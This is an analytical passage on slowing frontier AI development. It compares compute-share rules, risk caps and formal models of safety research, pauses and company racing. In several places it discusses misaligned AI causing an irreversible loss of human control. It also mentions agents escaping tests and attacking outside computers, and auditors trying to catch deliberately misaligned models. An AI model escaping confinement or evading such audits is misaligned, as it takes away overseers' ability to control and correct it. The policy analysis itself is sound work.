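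The group says that 40% equals roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. This is right if the period still lasts 18 months, when the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99^(3 × 18), or about 42%. But the aim is to lengthen the period, and over 30 months the same monthly limit allows a total risk of 1 − 0.99^(3 × 30), or about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company must stay below about 0.57% a month. A monthly cap therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, because a company could otherwise cancel the benefit of a slowdown by staying in a dangerous period for longer.

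A 1% risk per month is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose such a high number because it thinks even 1% would be extremely hard to achieve when AI is improving very fast.

The cap's flexibility also makes it easier to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule would make both harder, because whether a company used 70% of its chips to serve customers is a matter of fact. Companies would also get little credit in a monthly estimate for research that might prove useful years later, whereas a minimum share of compute for safety would fund it.

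### Why fixed shares slow AI at the wrong time

Like Carlsmith and Bostrom, the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when mistakes are more dangerous and researchers have better AI to help them. The group estimated the rules' effects with its own model of AI progress, using the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, with the rules starting once AI could fully automate software engineering. Fixed minimum shares lengthened development, but most of the added time came at relatively low levels of capability, which is nearly the opposite of what the group wants. Under the nine-month rule, progress was faster than under fixed shares at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones.

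This is because AI speeds up its own development, so the early stages take longest. Suppose capability rises in four equal steps that take 8, 5, 3 and 2 months at full speed, and that the United States can accept 12 months of delay. The table compares slowing every step by the same proportion with saving the delay for the end.

| Step | Full speed | Same slowdown throughout | Late slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
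| 1 | 8 months | 13.3 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 5 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 30 | 30 |

If the slowdown is the same at every step, almost nine of the 12 extra months fall in the first two steps, and the last and most dangerous step gains little more than one month. Growing compute makes this worse, since 5% of a company's chips will do more research each month. A government could correct for this by starting with a large capabilities share and then reducing it, but it would need to know roughly which step AI development had reached.

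*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, also favors saving the delay for "critical windows", when AI is useful for preparing but not yet very dangerous. A short pause before such a window only postpones it, and the resulting overhang may shorten the window. The post recommends an adjustable cap on all the compute a company uses for research, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. Limiting only the largest training runs would miss most of the research, because final training runs use about 10% of research compute.

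The case for waiting assumes that the government will act when the time comes. The AI Futures Project admits that the government might change its mind, or that people might still be arguing about whether AI has reached the agreed level when it has already passed more dangerous ones. Its members disagree about whether strict limits would do good yet, but they all want to start moderate ones now so that regulators and companies can practise. Their preferred trial would require companies to use at least 5–20% of their computing power for safety.

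### Could the United States do this alone?

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no existing law mentions how companies divide their compute. The commenter estimated that passing a new law, setting up an agency and writing the rules would take four to six years. In August, members of the group expected AI to automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, so the rules could easily come too late.

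Another commenter pointed out that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and when Covid-19 arrived. A serious enough AI incident might lead Congress to act as quickly, but a quick vote wouldn't supply trained auditors or a workable definition of safety research, which is a good reason to hold trials first. The law would also have to guarantee auditors the access that companies now grant voluntarily.

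China is the other obstacle. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4–8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers rely partly on American algorithms and on distillation (training their own models on the answers of American ones), so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. American companies also can't yet protect their models from the best state hackers, so if they race ahead, China may steal what they build.

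A year would cover the 12-month delay in the table above, but not much more. The group expects an international agreement to gain years or even decades, but it would take longer to negotiate and need much stronger checks.

### The Institute for Progress's plan

The same month, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a less restrictive kind of pacing. The government and the companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute elsewhere. Some would go to serving customers and building useful applications, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rest would go to making AI safer or helping society withstand AI's effects.

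The plan has no fixed shares. Suppose the company uses 20 of its 50 units of capabilities compute for research beyond a threshold, and it moves 10 of those to customers and 10 to safety and protection. It then has 55 units for customers, 15 for safety and protection, and 30 for capabilities, six times as many as the minimum shares would allow. The Institute for Progress expects that capabilities could still advance much faster than they do today.

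Waiting for evidence of danger before slowing down wastes less if automated research turns out to be harmless. But this approach depends on its thresholds, and Anthropic found its own very hard to apply. One of the institute's example thresholds is an AI system discovering an efficient way to break widely used encryption. Another is a misaligned system causing a set amount of harm, which would be too late if the first serious failure left no chance to recover.

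Fist and colleagues don't think automated research justifies moving resources yet. Most of their 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful anyway. They want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, and $80 million a year for a system to detect new germs early. Such defences could also allow capabilities to advance further before slowing becomes necessary.

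They also want much more research on ways to verify how a data centre uses its chips, a field in which barely 50 people work. Power meters, for example, might show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. This could help enforce a minimum share for customers, but it wouldn't settle what counts as safety research. The institute says it may be impossible even in principle to verify that a company is training a model only to improve its alignment.

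The most disputed part of the plan is its aim to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years at best. The institute would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and protect those models from theft. A longer lead would let American companies spend more time on safety before a rival caught up. A reader of Fist and Khan's shorter version objected that this aim seems to contradict the rest of the plan, because staying further ahead presumably means continuing to accelerate capabilities.

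The objection is only partly right, since the United States can also extend its lead by slowing China down. Chip controls and better security do this without making American models more capable. But the institute also wants more electricity and data centres for American companies. If our company's compute grows from 100 units to 200 and it still uses half for capabilities, its capabilities compute doubles to 100 units. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, it could use only 10 units for capabilities. The institute's plan wouldn't require any company to use a longer lead for safety, so the extra compute could instead speed up the research that the thresholds are meant to restrain.

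## A model of what a month of delay is worth

All the rules that the AI Futures Project proposed would provide more time, more safety research or both. Their value depends on how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a formal model built around this quantity, called safety productivity. In the main example, a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. If safety research were half as productive, the reduction would be about 1.5 points, and if it achieved nothing, delay would do slight harm.

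### How the model works

The model follows one company through the same period as the AI Futures Project's example of a risk cap, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model has four parts:

1. The company divides its compute, K, into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers. The shares add up to 1, and K grows whatever the company does.
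2. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. Its monthly rise is F′ = φ(F) × √(xK), where φ(F) is how much a model of capability F helps with research. Four times as much research compute doubles the speed.
3. Safety knowledge, S, starts at 0 and grows each month by σ × y(s). Here σ is safety productivity, meaning the knowledge gained in a month at the usual safety share, and y(s) adjusts it for a larger or smaller share.
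4. Capability and knowledge together set the hazard, which is roughly the chance of a catastrophe in a month if none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)F′]e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability F. The term k(F) is step hazard, the danger of each unit of progress, so k(F)F′ is the danger from a month's progress. The factor e^(−S) is the share of the danger that remains after safety research. This share is half when S is 0.69 and a quarter when S is 1.39. In a pause, F′ is zero, so only state hazard remains, and the danger from it shrinks as S grows.

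The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole period. An H of 1.386, for example, gives a 75% chance.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe with a risk cap | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
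| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up |
| Usual shares for capabilities, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of K | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption |
| Rise in φ(F) over the period | Tenfold | Gan's assumption |
| Split of the danger at full speed | Half state hazard, half step hazard | Gan's assumption |
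| Timing of the danger | Three quarters comes after F passes 0.5 | Gan's assumption |
| σ | 0.0861 a month | Gan chose it to produce the 40% |

Because AI speeds up its own development, capability takes 15 months to get halfway and three more to get the rest of the way. Three quarters of the danger therefore falls in those last three months.

Company accounts provide a rough check on the model's assumed shares of compute. In a companion paper, Gan cites Anthropic's figure that safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If research uses 50–80% of the company's compute, safety gets 3–5% of the total, close to the assumed 5%. But paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, well below the assumed 45%.

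### What a year's pause achieves

With σ at 0.0861, a month of research at the usual safety share removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3%, of all later hazard. Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start while keeping its usual safety share, then carries on as before. For simplicity, its compute also stops growing during the pause.

The year's research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861) = 0.356, which cuts H from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds some danger from the existing model, but its state hazard starts at only 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn, so it adds 0.018 over the year. The new total is 0.511, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

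This fall to 40% is an input to the model, because Gan picked σ to produce it. The AI Futures Project had given 40% as the likely result of a risk cap, and Gan treated the cap as a 12-month pause. The calculation therefore shows that, for the group's judgement to hold, safety research would have to remove a twelfth of the remaining danger every month for a year.

Gan doesn't give the result of the same pause with less productive research, but we can calculate it by putting other values of σ into the same equation. If research is half as productive, the year multiplies later hazard by 0.596 and waiting adds 0.022, for a total hazard of 0.849, or a 57% chance of catastrophe. If research is completely unproductive, later hazard stays at 1.386 and waiting adds 0.028, so the chance is about 76%, slightly worse than with no pause.

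The pause is a good bet in this example even if safety research is weak, because the first model is so much safer than the later ones that waiting does little harm. The pause would break even if that research were only about 2% as productive as Gan assumed.

The result for useless research changes if compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan finds that such a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%. Overhang reduces risk here because the company resumes with more chips, so it passes through the most dangerous stages faster and accumulates less state hazard. But this assumes that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the jump after a pause could do more harm than the shorter exposure prevents.

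### Raising the safety share without slowing down

The company could instead take compute from customers and raise the safety share from 5% to 25%, while capabilities advance at full speed. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, because people learn from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

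Five times the usual share therefore multiplies learning by 0.5 + 0.5 × √5, or about 1.6. The extra knowledge builds up slowly, cutting the hazard by 27% after six months and by 62% after 18 months. This timing suits the example because most of the danger comes at the end.

The table compares the chance of catastrophe under three policies, from a starting chance of 75%. In the last column, the company uses 25% of its compute for safety and 7.7% for capability research, close to the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, so it finishes a year late. The last two columns are Gan's results. Only the 40% in the pause column is Gan's, and the rest of that column repeats the sum above.

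| Safety productivity | 12-month pause, safety share stays at 5% | No delay, safety share of 25% | Safety share of 25% and slower capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 40% | 46% | 16% |
| Half | 57% | 60% | 40% |
| A quarter | 67% | 68% | 60% |
| None | 76% | 75% | 80% |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because compute stays fixed during the pause but grows throughout in the other two. Still, the benefits of slowing capabilities and accelerating safety both clearly depend on how productive research is. When productivity falls by half, each policy loses about half its benefit or somewhat less. Doing both works far better than either alone if research is productive. If research is useless, doing both is the worst choice, because it keeps the company at dangerous levels of capability for longer.

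Cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 25% would lose them about a quarter of the value of AI services during the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of the compute they get, so they would keep √(25/45), or about 75%, of it. They would still get each new model on time.

### Learning first, then repeating the original path

Gan's most protective policy makes much fuller use of the delay by having the company put all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. That is 20 times the usual share. Because of diminishing returns, it multiplies learning by only 2.74, but that is enough to halve the danger every 2.9 months.

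The company then goes through the development it would have done anyway, exactly a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research can go at the original pace with an eighth of the compute instead of half. The company can divide the other seven eighths between safety and customers. The table shows three versions.

| Version | Shares after the learning phase (capabilities, safety, customers) | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services over two years | Loss over five years |
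|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for a year, then put all spare compute into safety | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for a year, then return to the usual safety share | 12.5%, 5%, 82.5% | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share the spare compute | 21%, 40%, 39% | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

In the safest version, customers get nothing for two and a half years. The loss over five years looks small only because services grow so fast in the model that five years of them are worth almost 14 times as much as two years. A company seems very unlikely to survive the first two years of this plan without public money, and its investors would also have to believe that the growth was coming.

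The same reasoning shows when a government can promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. Gan sets the cap at a hazard of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap. Getting it down to the cap takes 5.8 halvings, or 17.2 months with all compute on safety research. The government has 30 months, which is the 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay it allows.

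If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the assumed value, no policy can keep both promises. Learning first and then repeating the original path can keep both if productivity is at least 69% of that value. Between 57% and 69%, the model doesn't establish whether any policy can. A government that announced a cap and a deadline now would not know whether it was possible to meet both.

### Who gives up the compute?

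In the companion paper, Gan supposes that customers can give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Making most of the same sacrifice at the beginning lowers it to 51%. The best such plan starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% by the time capability reaches the halfway point.

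Customers give up less when the company does safety research early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. Early research is also more valuable because it protects against everything that comes later.

Taking compute from capability research delays the end of development by about three days for each percentage point moved. In the main example, a point taken from capability research lowers the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to grow before each new level of capability. But the delay also makes customers wait for better models. Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they can use all the compute that becomes free when development ends. If they can't, taking it from capability research sacrifices less.

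The answer also depends on how much of a company's compute goes to capability research. If the share is over 64%, slowing that research slightly is the cheaper option even if customers could use all the compute this frees. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share spent on capability research could still be below 64%. If the share is higher than that, a small slowdown in capabilities may be the cheapest way to accelerate safety.

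### When is a later month worth more?

Gan gives a simple formula for the value of a month's pause:

value = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard during the pause itself. At the start, the value is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117, so a one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The value falls as development continues, because less hazard remains and the model in use is more dangerous. It becomes negative after month 15.9.

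This contradicts the advice of Carlsmith, the AI Futures Project and Bostrom, who all want most of the delay to come late. The AI Futures Project's favourite rule, the risk cap, does badly in the main example because the company slows down only when the hazard reaches the cap, so it uses up its 12 months while holding models that are already dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 64.5%. With half the productivity, the same cap causes a delay of 25 months and raises the chance to about 82%.

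The result reverses if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. When Gan lets productivity triple over the period, a cap that uses a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 65 percentage points, slightly more than the 63 points from combining slower research with a 25% safety share. The case for late delay therefore depends mostly on whether better AI will make safety research much more productive.

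The best time for a single 12-month pause depends less on the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that the company moves its compute from capability research to safety during the pause, then follows its original path. The table gives the best starting month under four assumptions.

| Productivity at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance with the best start |
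|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In the last row, both reasons for waiting apply. By month 9.2, a month of research produces 22% more knowledge than at the start, and 14% more of that knowledge survives until the end, so the research is about 39% more useful. Yet waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points, while pausing at all lowers it by 45. A government that can get a pause at the beginning and isn't sure of getting one later should take the early pause.

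"At once" in this table means when the model begins, which is when AI can fully automate software engineering, not today. Gan's early pause would therefore come rather late by the calendar.

### Bostrom's late pause

Bostrom expects the greatest gains even later, once researchers have the finished system to study. His models also count something that Gan's doesn't, which is that people die of other causes while they wait. In his simplest model of when to launch, the wait that gives people alive today the longest lives is

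t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if launched now, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. The other two terms are yearly death rates: m₀ is today's rate, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400.

Suppose p is 50%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under the formula is zero, because progress is too slow to justify any delay. The best wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, and 1.7 years at 90%. It shortens at the higher rates because little risk is left to remove after a few years. Gan's assumed productivity removes about 64% in a year, which would mean a wait of roughly three years.

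Safety productivity therefore matters as much to Bostrom's answer as to Gan's, but differently. When research is less productive, each month of delay achieves less, but more months may be needed to make AI safe enough to launch. Below some level of productivity, waiting stops being worthwhile for people alive today. Someone who also counted future generations would wait much longer. In a preface to the paper, Bostrom says he planned to work out the timing that minimises the risk of an existential catastrophe, but set that aside and may never do it.

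Damon Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighed safety progress against the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He noted that selfish people should accept even more risk, since they gain nothing from making the world safer after their deaths. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage such people to launch sooner, and would not always reduce the total risk.

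Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause afterwards can imply a large speedup. In one of his scenarios, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but for some levels of risk the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

Bostrom and Gan disagree most about how dangerous it is to keep a powerful system without releasing it. In Bostrom's main models, AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it, so researchers can safely study the finished system in confinement. In Gan's model, the system is dangerous as soon as it exists. At the end of the full-speed path, its state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so keeping it for a month would carry a risk of over 40%. The attacks by AI agents on outside computers in July 2026 are some reason to doubt that companies can confine much more capable agents. If companies can't, a pause has to start before the finished system exists.

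Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90%. The tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish these two. They still help, because the planner can launch soon after a run of passes and wait after a run of failures. This works better than fixing the length of a pause in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

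### Is standing still safe?

Delay could also do harm by keeping the world in a dangerous situation for longer. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the best-known version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because the world spends less time at each level of technology and gets rich sooner, which makes people willing to give up more for safety.

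Suppose a technology carries a 1% risk each month until a better one replaces it. If the replacement takes 20 months to arrive, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If it takes 10 months, the total is under 10%. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

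Gan's model gives the same result when safety research achieves nothing. Slower capability research then adds months of state hazard without reducing the step hazard, which is why the combined policy raised the chance of catastrophe to 80%. A rule that made researchers use old models would raise it to about 92%, because the rule slows development most near the end.

But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about speeding up everything, while the disputes over AI are mostly about speeding up some things and slowing others. A company can pause capability research and still make progress on safety. The argument is a good reason to oppose a pause in which nobody does safety research, such as one that sends all compute to customers, but a weak reason to oppose one that funds safety research, unless that research is close to useless.

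### Time now and time later

Faster progress later may partly offset a slowdown today, years before Gan's model begins. In the 2023 debate over Conjecture's criticism of RLHF, one commenter argued that faster progress now partly causes slower progress later. Making AI look a year better today might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, since chips, investment and training new researchers also take time. If a year of safety work shortly before dangerous AI arrives is worth twice as much as a year now, losing a year now and getting half a year back later leaves the total value of safety work unchanged.

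The same calculation applies to slowing down. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, a slowdown that gains a year now and gives up half a year later is worth 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If a later year is worth ten times as much, the slowdown is worth 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. The commenter thought that most safety work at the time was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. Even so, they judged that faster progress had probably been harmful since around GPT-3, though they were unsure whether they would still think so in hindsight.

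The conclusion depends on the claim that half the time lost to faster progress now is regained later, when progress slows. In preliminary, unpublished work, another participant had compared past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that progress slowed after a large jump. If this finding is right, slowing down now would gain time without shortening the time available later.

### Nobody has measured safety productivity

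Gan's model depends almost entirely on σ, and the only evidence for its value is the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap would lower the danger to 40%. Other guesses are very different. In 2022, McAleese estimated that a superintelligence built at the time would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. In Gan's model, a one-year pause produces a one-point gain if productivity (σ) is about a twentieth of the assumed value.

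The two guesses could both be right, because McAleese was thinking of a small field of human researchers, while Gan's model begins when AI can write all the code. But they differ by a factor of 20, which is enough to determine whether a pause would change humanity's chances a lot or hardly at all.

The 75% is also disputed. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of an extremely bad outcome were 5–10%. If the danger at full speed were 5%, the same year's pause would lower it to about 2%, a reduction of 3 points instead of 35. That is still more than the 0.75% of people who die in an average year. With a twentieth of the productivity, the reduction would be 0.15 points, and people alive today would do better not to wait.

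Gan also keeps the danger at full speed at 75% when productivity changes, which amounts to assuming that people have the right overall estimate but the wrong reasons for it. If the models are instead equally dangerous at either level of productivity, halving productivity raises the danger at full speed to 93.5%, because the company's ordinary safety work also provides less protection.

Several other assumptions matter less than this but could still change a decision:

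- Knowledge gained from weaker models continues to work on stronger ones. If half of it is lost by the end, the best early pause leaves a 31% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%. Anthropic's trouble in carrying a method from tiny models over to Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that some loss is likely.
- Safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. It seems odd that 5% of eight times as many chips should teach researchers no more. If learning grows with the amount, a 25% safety share lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44 points rather than 29.
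- Safety research doesn't advance capabilities. If a fifth of safety compute does, the gain from the 25% share falls only slightly, from 29 points to 28. The gain from a pause that moves research compute to safety falls from 55 points to 49, because capabilities keep creeping forward during it.
- The danger ends when AI beats top experts, perhaps because a system that people still control can help align its successors. If state hazard continues instead, the early policies do slightly better than before, and late slowing does much better.
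- The company follows the rules, and its rivals appear only as a 12-month limit on delay.

Researchers can't measure safety productivity directly, because the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent has never happened. They could instead track how often auditors miss deliberately misaligned models. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to train such models and see whether its tests caught them. If auditors missed 40% of them one year and 20% the next, and if the danger fell in proportion, safety productivity would be about two thirds of the value Gan assumed. That is just below the 69% at which learning first is sure to keep both of a government's promises. But auditors can practise only on faults that somebody has thought to plant, and a superintelligence may have others.

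## A model of two companies that can race or wait

Gan's model has only one company, which obeys the rules, so it can't show whether rivals would slow down by choice. Less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* under what conditions two companies that care only about profit would slow AI development without a government forcing them to.

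### How the game works

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing as fast as it can). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. If g is 0.5, safety advances half as fast as a racing company's capability.

A disaster becomes possible only once the more capable company passes the level of safety. A disaster would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard may grow as the leading company gets further ahead of safety. It is a state hazard, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

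A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's capability. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.2, a year of racing raises a company's profit by 49% if its rival waits and by 22% if its rival also races.

Pacing, in this game, means that both companies advance at speed g and stay level with safety. To compare this with racing, start with both companies exactly level with safety and let the hazard above that level be a constant λ a year. The companies discount future profits at a rate r. Each company's expected profits, measured in years of its current profit, are then:

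- both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Profits grow more slowly under pacing, but no disaster ends them. Under racing they grow faster, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Joint pacing beats joint racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

With our numbers, α − β is 0.2 a year. When g is 0.5, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.10 a year. If safety speeds up and g rises to 0.8, the cutoff falls to 0.04. With a discount rate of 0.3 and g at 0.5, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit, while racing is worth 4 years if the hazard is 0.15 and 6.25 years if it is 0.06.

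### Racing, pacing or either

This formula compares payoffs. It tells us which outcome the companies would prefer, but not which one they will reach. For that we need the equilibria, the pairs of strategies that neither company could improve on by changing its own. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- **Only racing.** Below a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last, because either company would do better by racing forever, whatever its rival did.
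- **Both.** Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- **Only pacing.** Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Pacing therefore becomes possible at the payoff cutoff, but the companies can still end up racing when the danger is well above it. When both slow down, each gives up some growth but avoids some of the harm from its rival's growth. A company that slows down alone gives up growth without avoiding any of that harm, so the danger must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile.

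The table applies these cutoffs to our example.

| Hazard per year | Safety advances at 0.5 | Safety advances at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Only racing | Only racing |
| 0.06 | Only racing | Both |
| 0.15 | Both | Only pacing |
| 0.25 | Only pacing | Only pacing |

Faster safety progress and a greater hazard both favour pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows with distance from safety, because patient companies care more about the later, more dangerous years of a race.

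In the middle region, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company with a small lead considers slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Slowing down would give the company a short period of safety, but it would lose its lead, and its expected profits would be about 1.5% lower than if it raced at once. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to wait.

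The companies can hold each other to pacing by threatening to race from then on if either breaks away. In this region, a credible public promise could be enough to start a slowdown, so Altman's quick endorsement of Amodei's call matters. Where racing is the only equilibrium, such promises wouldn't last, and a government would have to change the companies' incentives or limit their speed.

### What faster safety research can do

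Faster safety work can make pacing an equilibrium where it wasn't one before. At a hazard of 0.06, this happens when g rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But racing remains an equilibrium too, so the companies may keep racing.

With a constant hazard, fast enough safety progress eliminates racing, as in the table's third row. Racing can persist if the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety. When safety moves almost as fast as the companies, racing companies pull ahead of it slowly, so they face little danger for a long time. In our example, racing persists at any safety speed below 1 if each unit of capability beyond safety adds less than 0.04 to the yearly hazard.

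The companies' choice also depends on how far behind safety is when they consider slowing down. With a constant hazard of 0.15 and g at 0.5, two equally capable companies will pause if safety needs less than about a year to catch up. If it needs longer, they prefer to keep racing, because they would lose growth while waiting and the danger would continue. Raising g to 0.8 extends the longest acceptable wait to about 2.3 years. If AI is already far ahead of safety, profit alone is therefore unlikely to produce a pause.

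The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the people it would harm, pacing would be easier. They also can't choose how much to spend on safety, so the model doesn't show whether a race would take money and compute away from the research that g represents.

### Hidden models

A company can respond to a rival speeding up only if it knows the rival has done so. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between building a model and releasing it, during which the other company can't see the model. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, the lead equals three months of racing, and the rival can't close that lead by racing too.

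The longest delay the companies can tolerate depends on the hazard. In our example, pacing remains possible with a delay of up to about three years if the hazard is 0.15. If the hazard is 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about six months.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could check a company's safety promises and also shorten the delay by telling rivals, or a regulator that both companies trust, how capable its unreleased models are. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models has a drawback if its research continues, because rivals will find it harder to see how far the company has got unless the evaluators report it.

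In the model, a hidden system is neither profitable nor dangerous until it is released. Real systems can be both before release, because companies use them for research and their agents can escape from tests. Secrecy may therefore be more dangerous than it is in the model.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

An older model leads to a nearly opposite conclusion about secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some natural capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Choosing a lower s therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

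The result depends on enmity, which is how much a team minds another team's success. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the teams' natural capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
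|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger here rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls when teams know less about each other's progress, because a team has more to gain from cutting corners when it knows a rival is close.

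The two models give different results because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model decides only once, before a single winner emerges. In the newer game, companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, so they can use what they learn to reward restraint. The newer game better fits today's companies, which release AI models every few months. The older model may become more relevant near the end of a race, if one last advance would decide the winner.

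*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that companies shift resources from safety to speed when more of them compete. Above a certain number of competitors, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

There is a little experimental evidence on behavior in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. They often chose it even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%. Participants don't face the consequences that company heads do, but the result supports the worry that a leader's slowdown won't necessarily make its rivals more cautious.

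### Does safer technology invite more risk?

Safety research can also weaken restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's game includes two ways to make AI safer. Raising g makes pacing easier to sustain, but lowering the hazard of AI that has already passed the safety level makes racing more attractive.

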